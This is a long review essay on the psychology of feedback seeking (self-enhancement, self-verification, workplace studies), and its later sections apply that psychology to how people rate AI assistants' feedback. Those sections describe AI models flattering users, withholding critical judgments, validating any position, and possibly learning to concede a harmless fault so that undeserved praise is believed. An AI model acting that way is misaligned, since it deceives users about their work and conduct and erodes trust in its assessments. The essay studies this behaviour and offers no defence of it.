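People can also leave a criticism unchallenged and fail to remember it. *Mnemic Neglect* (Sedikides, Green and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which people read a list of good and bad behaviours and then took a surprise memory test. In one, participants completed a 45-item personality test on a computer, which then displayed behaviours supposedly predicted by their answers. Half were told that they were likely to do these things themselves, and half that the behaviours described someone else.

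People were worse at remembering behaviours such as making fun of others' looks when the behaviours were supposedly their own. Since the behaviours were the same in both conditions, the difference can't be due to some being more vivid than others. Self-protection is a better explanation than people paying less attention to claims about themselves that they considered absurd. The effect disappears if people first affirm themselves, which should make a criticism less painful without making it more plausible.

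Green, Sedikides and Gregg (2008) found that people recalled threatening feedback less well than other feedback, but recognized it just as well when they saw it again. For example, a writer telling a friend about an editor's letter might forget its harshest remark, but recognize it immediately when she rereads the letter.

The evidence on whether people forget criticism is mixed. In *How do we process feedback?*, a 2022 study with a similar design, people remembered positive feedback about themselves better than negative feedback, whatever their self-esteem. But *Memory for performance feedback*, a thesis that compared several theories of motivation, found that people remembered more about the aspects of their performance that had received negative feedback. One possible reason is that people think harder about criticism they intend to dispute or act on. Wyer and Frey's participants likewise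 remembered the arguments in favour of the test they had failed.

### Distrusting people who give praise

People with negative self-views sometimes doubt their admirers, so protecting their pride cannot be the only reason people doubt evaluators. Ashokkumar and Swann describe several studies that show this. When Kille and colleagues studied romantic compliments, some people with negative self-views explained that the compliments did not fit how they saw themselves. In two studies of marriage, people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought well of them. Vázquez, Gómez and Swann (2018) found that people who received overly positive feedback about a group identity disparaged whoever had given it.

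Ashokkumar and Swann explain this distrust by self-verification, but rational doubt would also produce it, as it did in the writer who doubted the editor's praise. The marriage studies fit self-verification somewhat better, because doubting her husband's judgement of her looks or intelligence does not in itself give a woman a reason to be less committed to him.

In Stake's experiment, students with low self-esteem did not distrust good results more than bad ones. The good results were at most 15 points above the students' own estimates, a gap that people in a preliminary test had found believable. So people who think badly of themselves may accept praise that is only slightly better than their own opinion.

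Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that an admirer can become more credible by also acknowledging a fault. They describe a related exercise by Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007), in which people wrote about why their partner admired them. This made people with low self-esteem happier and more satisfied with their relationship, and the benefits were still detectable two weeks later. The task was worded as if the partner's admiration were a fact, which may have discouraged people from questioning it.

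### What a rating of an evaluator measures

People's ratings of an evaluator reflect the quality of the feedback, how well it fits what they already believed, and how much they want to reject it. Suppose two editors are equally good judges, but one receives weaker stories, so he gives bad verdicts to 70% of his writers while the other gives them to 20%. If the writers react as Stake's students did, the first editor will average 4.25 out of 7 for accuracy (0.3 × 5.06 + 0.7 × 3.90) and the second 4.83. A magazine that kept the higher-rated editor would be rewarding luck, and either editor could raise his rating by being more lenient. Low ratings of an AI assistant that criticizes people's work may likewise reflect poor feedback or users' reactions to criticism.

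The magazine could compare editors using only the ratings from writers who received bad verdicts. This would remove the advantage of giving more praise, but an editor whose writers were more confident might still get lower ratings. The magazine also can't assume that all low ratings after bad verdicts are defensive, because an editor who wrongly rejects good writers deserves low ratings. It would need independent evidence of which verdicts were right.

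A study could also look at what people do with the feedback. In Stake's second experiment, students repeated the task after learning how they had done. Those with low or medium self-esteem improved more after a bad result than after a good one (by 6.9 versus 5.7 points for low, and 7.6 versus 5.0 for medium), while those with high self-esteem improved more after a good result (7.0 versus 6.1). Stake didn't ask these students how accurate they thought the feedback was, so we can't tell whether those who improved most after a bad result believed it.

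## When do people ask for feedback at work?

Employees often have to seek out feedback on their work. Ashford and Northcraft (1992) write in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize* that managers seldom review performance formally more than once a year, and that people at all levels are reluctant to give feedback informally.

In 1983 the management researchers Susan Ashford and L. L. Cummings proposed that employees get feedback either by asking for it directly or by watching for cues. Suppose the writer joins the staff of a television series. She can ask the head writer what he thinks of her dialogue, or she can notice how many of her lines he keeps.

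On this account, employees weigh the value of the information against the effort of getting it, the threat to their self-esteem, and the risk of looking weak or unsure. The invented numbers below show how the writer might compare her options.

| What she does | Value of the information | Effort | Threat to self-esteem | Risk of looking weak | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in a script meeting | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
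| Asks the head writer alone | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Watches which lines he keeps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

She should ask him alone. If she thought even this would make her look weak, and raised her rating of that harm from 2 to 4, she would do better to watch instead, although she would learn only half as much.

### Three motives

By 2003, when Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle reviewed the field, researchers agreed on three motives that affect whether people ask for feedback. *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior* (Anseel, Lievens and Levy, 2007) describes them. The instrumental motive is the wish for information that helps people reach their goals. The ego motive is the wish to protect self-esteem, and it usually discourages asking. The image motive is the wish to look good to other people. It also tends to discourage asking, though some employees ask in order to impress.

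The instrumental motive combines self-assessment with the wish to improve, and the ego motive resembles the protective side of self-enhancement. The image motive concerns what others think, so it has no counterpart in experiments where people choose feedback privately. Laboratory researchers have mostly tried to exclude it, as Kolditz and Arkin did when they had students post their answers in a sealed envelope.

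A field study by VandeWalle and colleagues (2000) supports the instrumental motive. Employees who were keen to develop their skills saw more value in feedback and sought it more often. Those with considerate supervisors saw fewer drawbacks to asking for feedback and also sought it more often. Several studies have found that newcomers seek more feedback than established staff, but this is weaker evidence for this motive because newcomers can also ask with less embarrassment.

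The main experiment on the ego motive is by Northcraft and Ashford (1990), who had people manage a portfolio of shares. Those who expected to do badly sought less feedback than those who expected to do well. Trope's experiments on diagnostic tests left open what people who expect to fail would choose, and this result suggests that at least some of them would rather not know. The value of the information is hard to use as an explanation, because feedback should be at least as useful to someone who is doing badly. Some participants had to request feedback in front of others, which reduced their requests only slightly, an effect that was marginally significant.

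### Asking in front of other people

Ashford and Northcraft thought that the portfolio experiment had made asking for feedback too inconspicuous, and that students cared too little about looking ignorant of shares, so they designed a stronger test. Sixty-seven students each played a manager who had half an hour to answer ten memos on a computer. Most of the memos required judgements about people. After choosing a response to each memo, students could request a paragraph on the implications of every option.

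Some students worked in a private cubicle. Others sat in a classroom between two observers, with their screen projected behind them. The observers could see each request for feedback but not the feedback itself, which came out of a printer. The researchers told some of the observed students that the observers were judging what kind of person they were, and told the others that the observers were not evaluating them.

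Students in the cubicle requested feedback an average of 6.5 times out of ten. Those with observers who were not judging them requested it 4.8 times, and those with observers who were judging them requested it 3.8 times. The feedback was the same in every setting, and students found it about equally useful, so its value can't explain the difference. Waiting for a printer may have discouraged some of the watched students, but both watched groups had to wait, so this doesn't explain the gap between them. The researchers tested the whole pattern rather than that gap, so the effect of being judged is less certain than the effect of the setting as a whole.

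Students in the more public settings also said afterwards that they were more nervous about asking, and this nervousness statistically accounted for about a third of the setting's effect. They were not reliably more anxious about the task itself, so they probably weren't just hurrying to get away.

The researchers also varied how often students thought other people asked. Students who heard that a typical participant had asked nine times made 6.5 requests on average, while those who heard that a typical participant had asked once made 2.7. But even the first group asked less often when observers were judging them (5.5 times, compared with 7.9 in private), so students apparently still worried about how they would look even when they believed that asking often was normal.

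This worry may be partly mistaken. In a second study, 312 managers at a college read about a colleague called Bob, who asked them for either feedback on his presentation or a copy of an article. If Bob had a history of superior performance, asking for feedback raised the average rating of his potential from 3.80 to 4.18. If his record was only average, asking made almost no difference (2.96 and 2.93). So asking was safest for those already doing well. However, the managers were judging an imaginary colleague who asked once, and they might be less patient with a real one who asked every week.

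### Do the people who need feedback most ask for it?

*How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) pooled 69 studies of feedback seeking in real or closely simulated workplaces. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error, between how often people sought feedback, by asking or watching, and other measures.

| Measure | Studies | Correlation with feedback seeking |
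|---|---|---|
| How much people value feedback | 8 | 0.44 |
| Transformational leadership | 3 | 0.33 |
| Amount of negative feedback received | 3 | 0.26 |
| Amount of positive feedback received | 4 | 0.23 |
| Confidence in one's ability to do the work | 5 | 0.21 |
| Goal of showing competence | 7 | 0.20 |
| Goal of learning | 10 | 0.14 |
| Job performance | 11 | 0.07 |
| Self-esteem | 4 | 0.04 |
| Lack of clarity about one's role | 9 | 0.00 |
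| Other uncertainty at work | 3 | −0.12 |
| Time in the organization | 11 | −0.19 |

Transformational leaders attend to each person's needs and encourage people to question how they work, which should make asking for feedback feel safer. The article's abstract lists high self-esteem among the factors associated with more feedback seeking, but the correlation of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from zero.

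People who saw more downsides to seeking feedback asked for it less (−0.25), but they watched for it about as much as others did (−0.01). This fits the theory, since watching doesn't show others that you need help.

People can need feedback because they are new, unsure of themselves or doing badly. New staff seek somewhat more feedback, but unsure staff don't. This is surprising because Ashford and Cummings, and many researchers after them, assumed that people seek feedback largely to reduce uncertainty. Trope and Ben-Yair's cadets chose more problems on the ability they were less sure of, but they had been assured that their instructors would not see the results. An employee who asks her manager reveals that she is unsure, which may deter her from asking. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because unsure employees didn't watch for cues any more than others did (−0.09).

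Poor performers seek feedback about as often as good ones. Needing feedback may still prompt people to ask for it, but the feedback may then reduce the need. A poor performer may ask and improve, or an unsure employee may ask and become sure, so that a survey taken afterwards finds no connection between need and asking. Anseel and colleagues point out that few studies followed people for long enough to check this. The studies also mostly compared different people, rather than the same person at different times. The writer might ask more often in weeks when she is unsure, even if unsure writers in general ask no more than confident ones.

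The researchers interpret the correlation with negative feedback as a sign that people who hear they are doing badly look for ways to improve. Their description of the results gives it as 0.46 instead of 0.26, but 0.46 is the figure for direct asking in a single study of 387 people. Causation could also run the other way, because people who ask for feedback will receive more of it. In that single study, people who asked more also received much more criticism but hardly any more praise (0.09). A later field study by Subodha Kumar and colleagues, which analysed about 11,000 feedback exchanges in four organizations, suggests why. Temple University's *Seek and Ye Shall Find* reports that employees who asked for feedback tended to receive lower scores but more detailed comments. They were also likely to ask again after a low score.

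On this evidence, managers have little reason to assume that employees who need feedback will ask for it. Ashford and Northcraft recommend that managers give more feedback without being asked, which would help employees who are unsure or expect bad news.

### From three motives to four

The pooled studies measured how often people sought feedback and didn't include experiments on which kind of feedback people choose, so they can't show whether an employee who asks often wants criticism, praise or confirmation. Anseel and colleagues had identified this problem in their 2007 review of 40 workplace studies. Management researchers usually counted requests and inferred a motive from what made the number rise or fall, while social psychologists studied what people wanted to hear about particular attributes.

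The 2007 review proposed replacing the three workplace motives with the four from social psychology. The instrumental motive would split into self-assessment and self-improvement, and the ego and image motives would both become forms of self-enhancement. Self-verification would be new, because none of the 40 studies had examined it. The framework came from Sedikides and Strube's tactician model, though the review didn't assume that self-enhancement is the ultimate aim at work.

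Self-verification might help explain the puzzle about uncertainty, because people who are sure of themselves may seek feedback to confirm their self-views, which would cancel or reverse the expected effect. Self-verification might also explain why self-esteem is unrelated to how often people ask for feedback. In experiments by Bernichon, Cook and Brown (2003), people with high self-esteem sought feedback that matched their view of their social competence, even when that feedback was negative, while people with low self-esteem sought positive feedback even when it didn't match. Both groups could therefore ask equally often but want different things. In an experiment by Giesler and colleagues, however, most people with low self-esteem chose an unfavourable summary, so it isn't safe to assume that the pattern Bernichon, Cook and Brown found also holds at work.

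Asking people what kind of feedback they want can reveal differences that a count of their requests would miss. In a survey of 170 medical residents at a Dutch university hospital, Janssen and Prins found that residents who wanted to learn sought more information that would help them improve and less that would flatter them. Residents who wanted to avoid looking incompetent sought more flattering information.

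Merging the ego and image motives is less convincing. In Ashford and Northcraft's experiment, the observers couldn't see the feedback, and each student would have learned the same thing about himself with or without them. Their presence changed only what they could learn about him. People may care about their reputation because it affects their self-esteem, but they may also care because it affects their pay. A writer who doesn't mind that her dialogue is bad still has a reason to hide it from the person who renews her contract.

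### Asking AI when no colleague can see

If the risk of looking weak discourages people from asking for feedback, they should ask more when a machine can answer. Experiments in the early 1990s found that people sought more feedback when they could request or receive it through a computer. AI assistants can now comment on almost any piece of work. Suppose the writer thinks an assistant's opinion of her dialogue is worth 4 points, takes no effort to get, and threatens her self-esteem as much as the head writer's would (2 points). With no risk of looking weak, asking the assistant has a net value of 2, compared with 1 for asking the head writer alone, so she should ask the assistant even though she thinks the head writer is the better judge.

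Software developers seem to make a similar choice. In the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), participants typically agreed that they turned to AI for feedback more quickly than to team members. At the start they disagreed that AI feedback was more helpful than team members' feedback for solving a current problem, and during the study they were undecided. The researchers conclude that asking AI is less of a hurdle, but the hurdle could be the effort of finding a free colleague rather than fear of looking weak.

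Research on new employees suggests more directly that concern for image affects whom people ask for help. According to the University of Amsterdam's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, newcomers who were most concerned not to appear incompetent were more likely to seek help from AI, which let them avoid showing a colleague that they needed it. Others asked colleagues partly to show initiative, so they benefited from having an audience, as Bob would when he has a good record.

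These newcomers were asking for help, which is not quite the same as asking how well they are doing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driving Mechanisms and Impact Effects of Artificial Intelligence Feedback-Seeking Behavior*, found no earlier research on why employees seek feedback from AI or what happens when they do. They cite a survey by the software company Oracle in which more than half of 8,000 people preferred asking AI for feedback to asking a manager. They also describe a study by Pei and colleagues (2024), in which people concerned about losing face brooded less about their relationships, were more motivated to learn and improved their performance when AI gave them negative feedback.

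An employee who asks AI to keep her questions from colleagues may also have to hide that she uses AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

Using AI may also make people less inclined to approach each other. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI. They were less willing to ask colleagues for help after tasks done with AI, especially brainstorming, but the reduction was smaller when colleagues could see the AI being used. The study measured intentions in imagined situations, and people often don't act on their intentions to seek feedback.

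None of these studies varied only whether colleagues could see an employee asking AI for feedback on her own work. Such an experiment would be the closest equivalent to Ashford and Northcraft's cubicle experiment, and it could separate the effect of concern about image from that of convenience.

Privacy also makes it easier to ask for praise. Ashford and Northcraft note that someone who seeks feedback when her work has plainly gone well may seem to be fishing for compliments. The writer would be embarrassed to ask the head writer what he liked best about her script, and to ask again an hour later, but she can ask an AI assistant as often as she likes. Without an audience, she has less reason to avoid either criticism or flattery, so which she asks for will depend more on her private motives.

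## Which kind of flattery does each motive predict that raters of AI answers will reward?

A writer who asks an AI assistant about her draft in private and then rates the answer can reward whatever she hoped to hear, so each motive implies a prediction about which answers will get high ratings. These predictions apply only when people rate feedback on themselves or their own work, because someone who rates a reply about a stranger's draft has no self-view at stake. AI researchers have already linked flattery to self-enhancement, but the other predictions are mostly inferences from psychology research.

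### What each motive should reward

Raters who want to see themselves more favourably should reward undeserved praise for their work and approval of their behaviour. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that flattery works between people because we readily accept praise that supports a favourable self-view, and that AI flattery can work in the same way.

Raters who want self-verification should reward agreement with their description of themselves. A writer who is sure she writes badly, for example, should like an assistant that agrees. This hardly sounds like flattery, and some definitions of sycophancy exclude it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 definition of social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's positive self-image, which would not cover an assistant that agrees too readily that a user is hopeless. Bhattacharjee,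 Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which includes agreement with both diminished and inflated self-beliefs. Du and colleagues give the example of a student who concludes from one failed exam that her whole future is ruined, and an AI that replies that she is probably right. The prediction that some raters will prefer such a reply to praise is an inference from self-verification theory.

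Raters who want to assess themselves should reward a clear verdict that would have been different if the work had been better or worse, but assistants often don't give one. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of people's actions with their direct replies to those people. In the replies, the models withheld 27.7% to 46.3% of their critical judgments, often by avoiding evaluation altogether.

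The calculation for the magazines shows how much less the writer learns when an assistant withholds criticism. Suppose an assistant judging drafts independently would criticize 20% of able writers and 80% of less able ones, but withholds 40% of its criticisms when it replies to the writer. It then criticizes only 12% of able writers and 48% of less able ones. If the writer starts with a 50% belief that she is able, criticism should still lower it to 20%. But a reply without criticism should raise it only to 63%, rather than to the 80% it would reach if the assistant withheld nothing.

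A rater can't tell from one reply whether feedback is diagnostic of her ability, because that depends on how the assistant responds to other people's drafts. She may reward an answer that merely sounds candid. If an assistant promised every user it would be blunt, pointed out one small fault and then praised the work, however good or bad the draft was, she would learn nothing about her ability. People may notice the problem only after many conversations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless because it would validate any position.

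Raters who want to improve should reward advice they can use, such as a rewritten sentence and the reason for the change. The interests of the students who built newspaper bridges suggest that these raters may also reward praise of their potential. "With a little polish, this could win prizes" sounds like help with improving, but the writer still doesn't know what to polish.

### Four replies to the same draft

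Suppose two writers submit equally good drafts, about average for unpublished work. One is sure that her prose is weak and the other is sure that hers is good, and both mention this to the assistant. Each then rates four replies:

- **Praise:** Her prose is superb, and the story is ready to send out.
- **Agreement:** She is right about her prose.
- **Verdict:** Among ten stories by unpublished writers, hers would rank about fifth for prose.
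- **Advice:** Six sentences have one adjective too many, and here is a better version of the first.

| Writer's view of her prose | Reply | Pleasantness | Accuracy | She will want to return if she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Praise | High | Low | Enhancement |
| Weak | Agreement | Low | High | Verification |
| Weak | Verdict | Medium | Medium | Assessment |
| Weak | Advice | Medium | Fairly high | Improvement |
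| Good | Praise | High | High | Enhancement or verification |
| Good | Agreement | High | High | Enhancement or verification |
| Good | Verdict | Low | Fairly low | Assessment |
| Good | Advice | Medium | Medium | Improvement |

The predictions for praise and agreement follow the 1987 crossfire experiment, in which people's feelings about feedback depended mostly on how favorable it was, while their belief in it depended mostly on how well it matched their view of themselves. The predictions for the verdict and the advice are less certain. They assume that people enjoy news that is better than they expected and believe news that is close to their own opinion.

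The hardest prediction is whether the writer who thinks her prose is weak will want to use the assistant again. In the experiments that Kwang and Swann pooled, the average effects on people's choice of evaluator were 0.13 for enhancement and 0.17 for verification. If people choose assistants similarly, writers with negative self-views should divide about evenly between one that praises them and one that agrees with those views. Praise should do better if they rate how much they would like to use each assistant again, because enhancement was stronger in the pooled studies when people rated feedback than when they had to choose.

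An assistant might please such writers most by conceding a fault before praising something else, as Ashokkumar and Swann advise human admirers to do. This could be good feedback if the criticism and the praise are both true. But a model trained on ratings might also learn to concede a harmless fault to make undeserved praise easier to believe.

An experimenter who tried this with real writers would have to keep the replies about equally long, because otherwise the advice might be rated higher only because it was longer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer than average was rated 5.56 points higher, a larger difference than for any other feature the study measured.

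### Why pooled preferences hide the difference

Praising the confident writer is almost the same as agreeing with her, so we can't tell from her ratings whether she wants self-enhancement or self-verification. Ratings of replies about people's conduct have the same problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed what they had done, and comments that such replies affirm people's existing beliefs and self-concept.

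Pooling many raters doesn't help if most of them have positive self-views. Suppose 70% of raters think well of their own prose, and every rater chooses between praise and criticism of it. The invented percentages below show how many would choose praise in two populations.

| Population | Confident writers | Self-critical writers | All writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All want enhancement | 62% | 62% | 62% |
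| All want verification | 80% | 20% | 62% |

A developer who sees only the last column can't tell the two populations apart. The first population's choices would train an assistant to flatter everyone. The second's could train it to favour praise for confident writers and criticism for self-critical ones, but only if the requests reveal what writers think of their prose. Otherwise the assistant can learn only that praise usually wins, and it will also flatter everyone. An assistant that praises all its users is therefore not good evidence that its raters wanted praise for its own sake.

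People's requests are also an unreliable guide to their self-views. A writer who apologizes for her weak prose may be modest, or may hope the assistant will contradict her. Researchers therefore need to measure self-views privately, before anyone sees a reply. They also need to separate people's views of a particular piece of work from their views of themselves, because a writer can think a draft is poor while believing that she generally writes well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly distinguish praise of a user's work from agreement with her beliefs about herself.

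### What a single rating measures

Many rating systems ask for one overall judgement, such as a thumbs-up or a choice of the better answer. This resembles asking people how much they liked their evaluator, and in the crossfire experiment their answers reflected both feelings and beliefs. Swann and colleagues calculated that whether the feedback was favourable accounted for 67% of the systematic variation in liking, while whether it matched people's self-views accounted for 9%. For perceived accuracy, the figures were 5% and 88%. If overall ratings work like liking did, raters will mostly reward praise, even when they don't believe it.

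That proportion may not be typical, since the two effects on attraction to an evaluator were almost equal in Kwang and Swann's pooled studies. Instructions could also change it. A rater told to pick the more accurate answer may rely more on her beliefs than one who picks the reply she prefers. Separate questions would reveal the mixture. For example, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked people separately how respectful and trustworthy an assistant was and how satisfied they were with it.

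The order of the questions may also matter. When Swann and colleagues asked about mood before accuracy, people liked a praising evaluator 5.58 points more than a critical one, on a scale from 2 to 18. When the questions about accuracy and competence came first, the gap was 2.19 points. So if raters judge an answer's accuracy before giving an overall rating, praise should lose much of its advantage. A test with AI answers should include a group that waits equally long without judging accuracy, in case the delay alone reduces the advantage.

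Quick ratings should also favour praise, as hurried judgements did in the experiments by Hixon and Swann. Du and colleagues expect users to accept AI flattery when they rely on quick impressions, and to question it when they compare it with their own experience. A hurried rater who skims four replies may notice little beyond their tone. With more time, a self-critical writer should find the praise less convincing and agreement with their self-criticism more convincing.

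But more time won't always reduce her preference for praise. Like the men who had three minutes to choose a partner for a short chat, she may decide that exaggerated praise is harmless and pleasant to hear. The prediction is therefore most likely to hold when comparing hurried raters with those who have just enough time to consult their self-views.

### When the predictions should change

The writer should value the verdict and the advice more if she thinks she can improve her prose. If she thinks good prose depends on inborn talent, and that talent matters to her, she should value praise more. A writer who is certain that her prose is weak should be more drawn to agreement, while one who has no idea how good it is should be more drawn to a verdict. These predictions assume that people respond to AI feedback as they would to human feedback under the same conditions.

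Unlike most human evaluators, an assistant is unlikely to reject the rater. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or an AI. On average, they expected the human to be considerably more judgemental. But people who preferred to talk to a human expected about equal judgement from both, so the difference may matter mainly to people who already favour AI.

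Kwang and Swann found that self-verification was stronger in relationships where criticism was less likely to mean rejection. By that reasoning, a self-critical writer should more readily accept agreement about her faults from an assistant than from an editor who might drop her. But if she wants that agreement mainly to keep other people's expectations realistic, she should care less about getting it from an assistant, which usually expects nothing of her. The assistant's agreement could still matter if she wants it because a stable self-view makes the world more predictable.

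An experiment could compare these effects by giving writers the same replies from an assistant, an editor they will never meet, and an editor who may hire them. If self-critical writers preferred agreement only from the editor they will never meet, neither fear of rejection nor predictability would seem to fully explain the preference.

### Results that would count against each prediction

If self-critical writers prefer feedback that agrees with their self-criticism, they may want verification, or they may find that feedback more credible. The 2022 study with student and expert evaluators suggests a way to tell which. Researchers could describe the same assistant to some writers as a basic chatbot and to others as a system that judges prose as well as professional editors do. If the preference disappeared in the second group, credibility would be the better explanation.

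For each prediction, the table gives a result that would count against it, assuming the replies are equally long and the researchers measured raters' self-views beforehand.

| Motive | Basis of the prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Du and colleagues link AI flattery to this motive | Self-critical writers find undeserved praise no more pleasant than an average verdict, and are no keener to return for it |
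| Self-verification | Inference from experiments on human feedback | Writers who are sure their prose is weak prefer praise to agreement as strongly as confident writers prefer praise to criticism, even with time to think |
| Self-assessment | Inference from experiments on diagnostic tests | Unsure writers who know how two assistants treat good and bad drafts choose the more diagnostic one only if they expect good news |
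| Self-improvement | Inference from studies of what feedback people want | Writers who are about to revise their drafts prefer praise of their potential to equally pleasant advice they can use |

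## How do people rate AI feedback on their own work, opinions and conduct?

Several experiments have asked people to rate or choose between AI assistants that commented on their conduct, opinions or writing. People generally prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that criticizes them, and often to a neutral one. But no published experiment seems to have compared users with positive and negative self-views, or deliberately tested praise against agreement with a user's self-criticism. Only those comparisons can separate self-enhancement from self-verification, so the existing experiments are better evidence of how much people reward affirmation than of why they do.

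### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments on AI feedback about conduct, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the AI model GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum.

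In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on roughly seven-point scales, when the assistant took their side.

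| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI adviser (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
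| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The feedback also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. So people gave lower ratings to the assistant that made them more willing to put things right, and their ratings did not reflect any desire to improve.

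Participants wrote down their impression of the AI before they rated it, so these were not snap judgements. They may have been rating the assistant partly on how accurate they thought it was. Many described the affirming assistant as objective, fair or honest, and they used such words about as often for the critical one. Someone who wanted the truth could therefore have rated flattery highly because she mistook it for an impartial judgement. As with the writer and the editor, a person who believes she behaved well has reason to trust an adviser who agrees, even if she doesn't care what he thinks of her.

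Participants did not prefer affirmation more strongly when the conduct was their own. They rated replies that took their side 0.46 points higher in quality in real conflicts, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 points higher in imagined ones. Someone who imagines being a stranger on Reddit has little self-esteem to protect and no self-view to confirm, so part of the preference may have other causes, such as agreeing with the poster or finding a condemning reply unpleasant to read. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the real conflicts were discussed over eight rounds, which gave participants much more to judge than the single reply in the imagined ones.

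In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that theirs came from another person. Those participants rated the replies 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more than the others did. But the label made no reliable difference to how much the reply changed participants' opinions of their own conduct. Doubts about the source also did little to stop feedback from changing how Stake's students saw themselves.

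These results fit both self-enhancement and self-verification if most participants already thought they had behaved reasonably. The two motives would conflict in an example from Cheng and colleagues, in which a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her. The reply contradicts her view of her conduct but protects her self-esteem. The published results don't show how users who blamed themselves rated such reassurance, because the researchers didn't ask participants how right they thought they had been until after the conversation.

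The researchers measured age, gender, attitudes to AI and personality, and none of these reliably changed how much people preferred the affirming assistant. Personality questionnaires of this kind include neuroticism, which tends to accompany low self-esteem, so strong self-verification might have led more neurotic participants to show a weaker preference. The lack of a reliable difference is only slight evidence against self-verification, because the questionnaire had just ten items for five traits, and someone with low self-esteem can still be sure that a quarrel was the other person's fault.

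The experiments also had no neutral assistant, so we can't separate how much people liked being affirmed from how much they disliked being condemned. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took a neutral reply as approval.

### Choosing between three assistants

Later experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant. The researchers told it to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because models tend to affirm users without being told to, they also had a model remove validating phrases from the neutral assistant's replies. The affirming assistant had the same instructions about tone and format, but supported the user's views and reasoning.

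In one experiment, 391 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it with one of the two assistants. The affirming assistant scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths), 0.54 higher on emotional support and 0.39 higher on certainty about what to do next. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily have been chance. So people did not just rate the affirming assistant higher on everything, as they might have if a pleasant conversation had influenced all their answers.

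The researchers had 500 other participants try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging assistant for three turns each, without labels and in random order. The challenging assistant questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. When asked which assistant they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%.

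People who chose the affirming assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, as we would expect of people who wanted to assess themselves. But they could not tell how diagnostic its opinion was.

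Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people chose the affirming assistant because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. The evidence that advice quality wasn't a reason is weaker. People were about equally likely to mention useful advice whichever assistant they chose, so usefulness doesn't explain why more people chose the affirming one, but it may still have mattered to many of them.

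People's stated wishes would not have predicted this result. The researchers asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal situation, either with an AI or with someone close to them. Those asked about an AI considered emotional and esteem support much less important than the other group did, but the two groups valued information about equally. As in the studies of feedback from humans, what people say they want can differ from what they choose.

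Three turns is a short conversation, and the experiments on haste suggest that people with negative self-views could lose their enthusiasm for an admirer once they had time to think. Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence that ordinary users don't lose theirs. They assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics invited bad advice, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting sleep. As the weeks passed, users of the affirming assistant found it more helpful and felt more understood by it, even though it didn't remember earlier conversations.

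However, they did not come to think much better of themselves. They were not reliably more inclined than users of the neutral assistant to rate themselves above the average person. They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above the people they knew, but this difference could have been due to chance.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found a clearer effect in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). After brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people were more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The effect may fade, or it may depend on the topic, since many of these conversations were about politics. People can also reward self-enhancing feedback without changing their view of themselves, since they can enjoy praise they don't believe.

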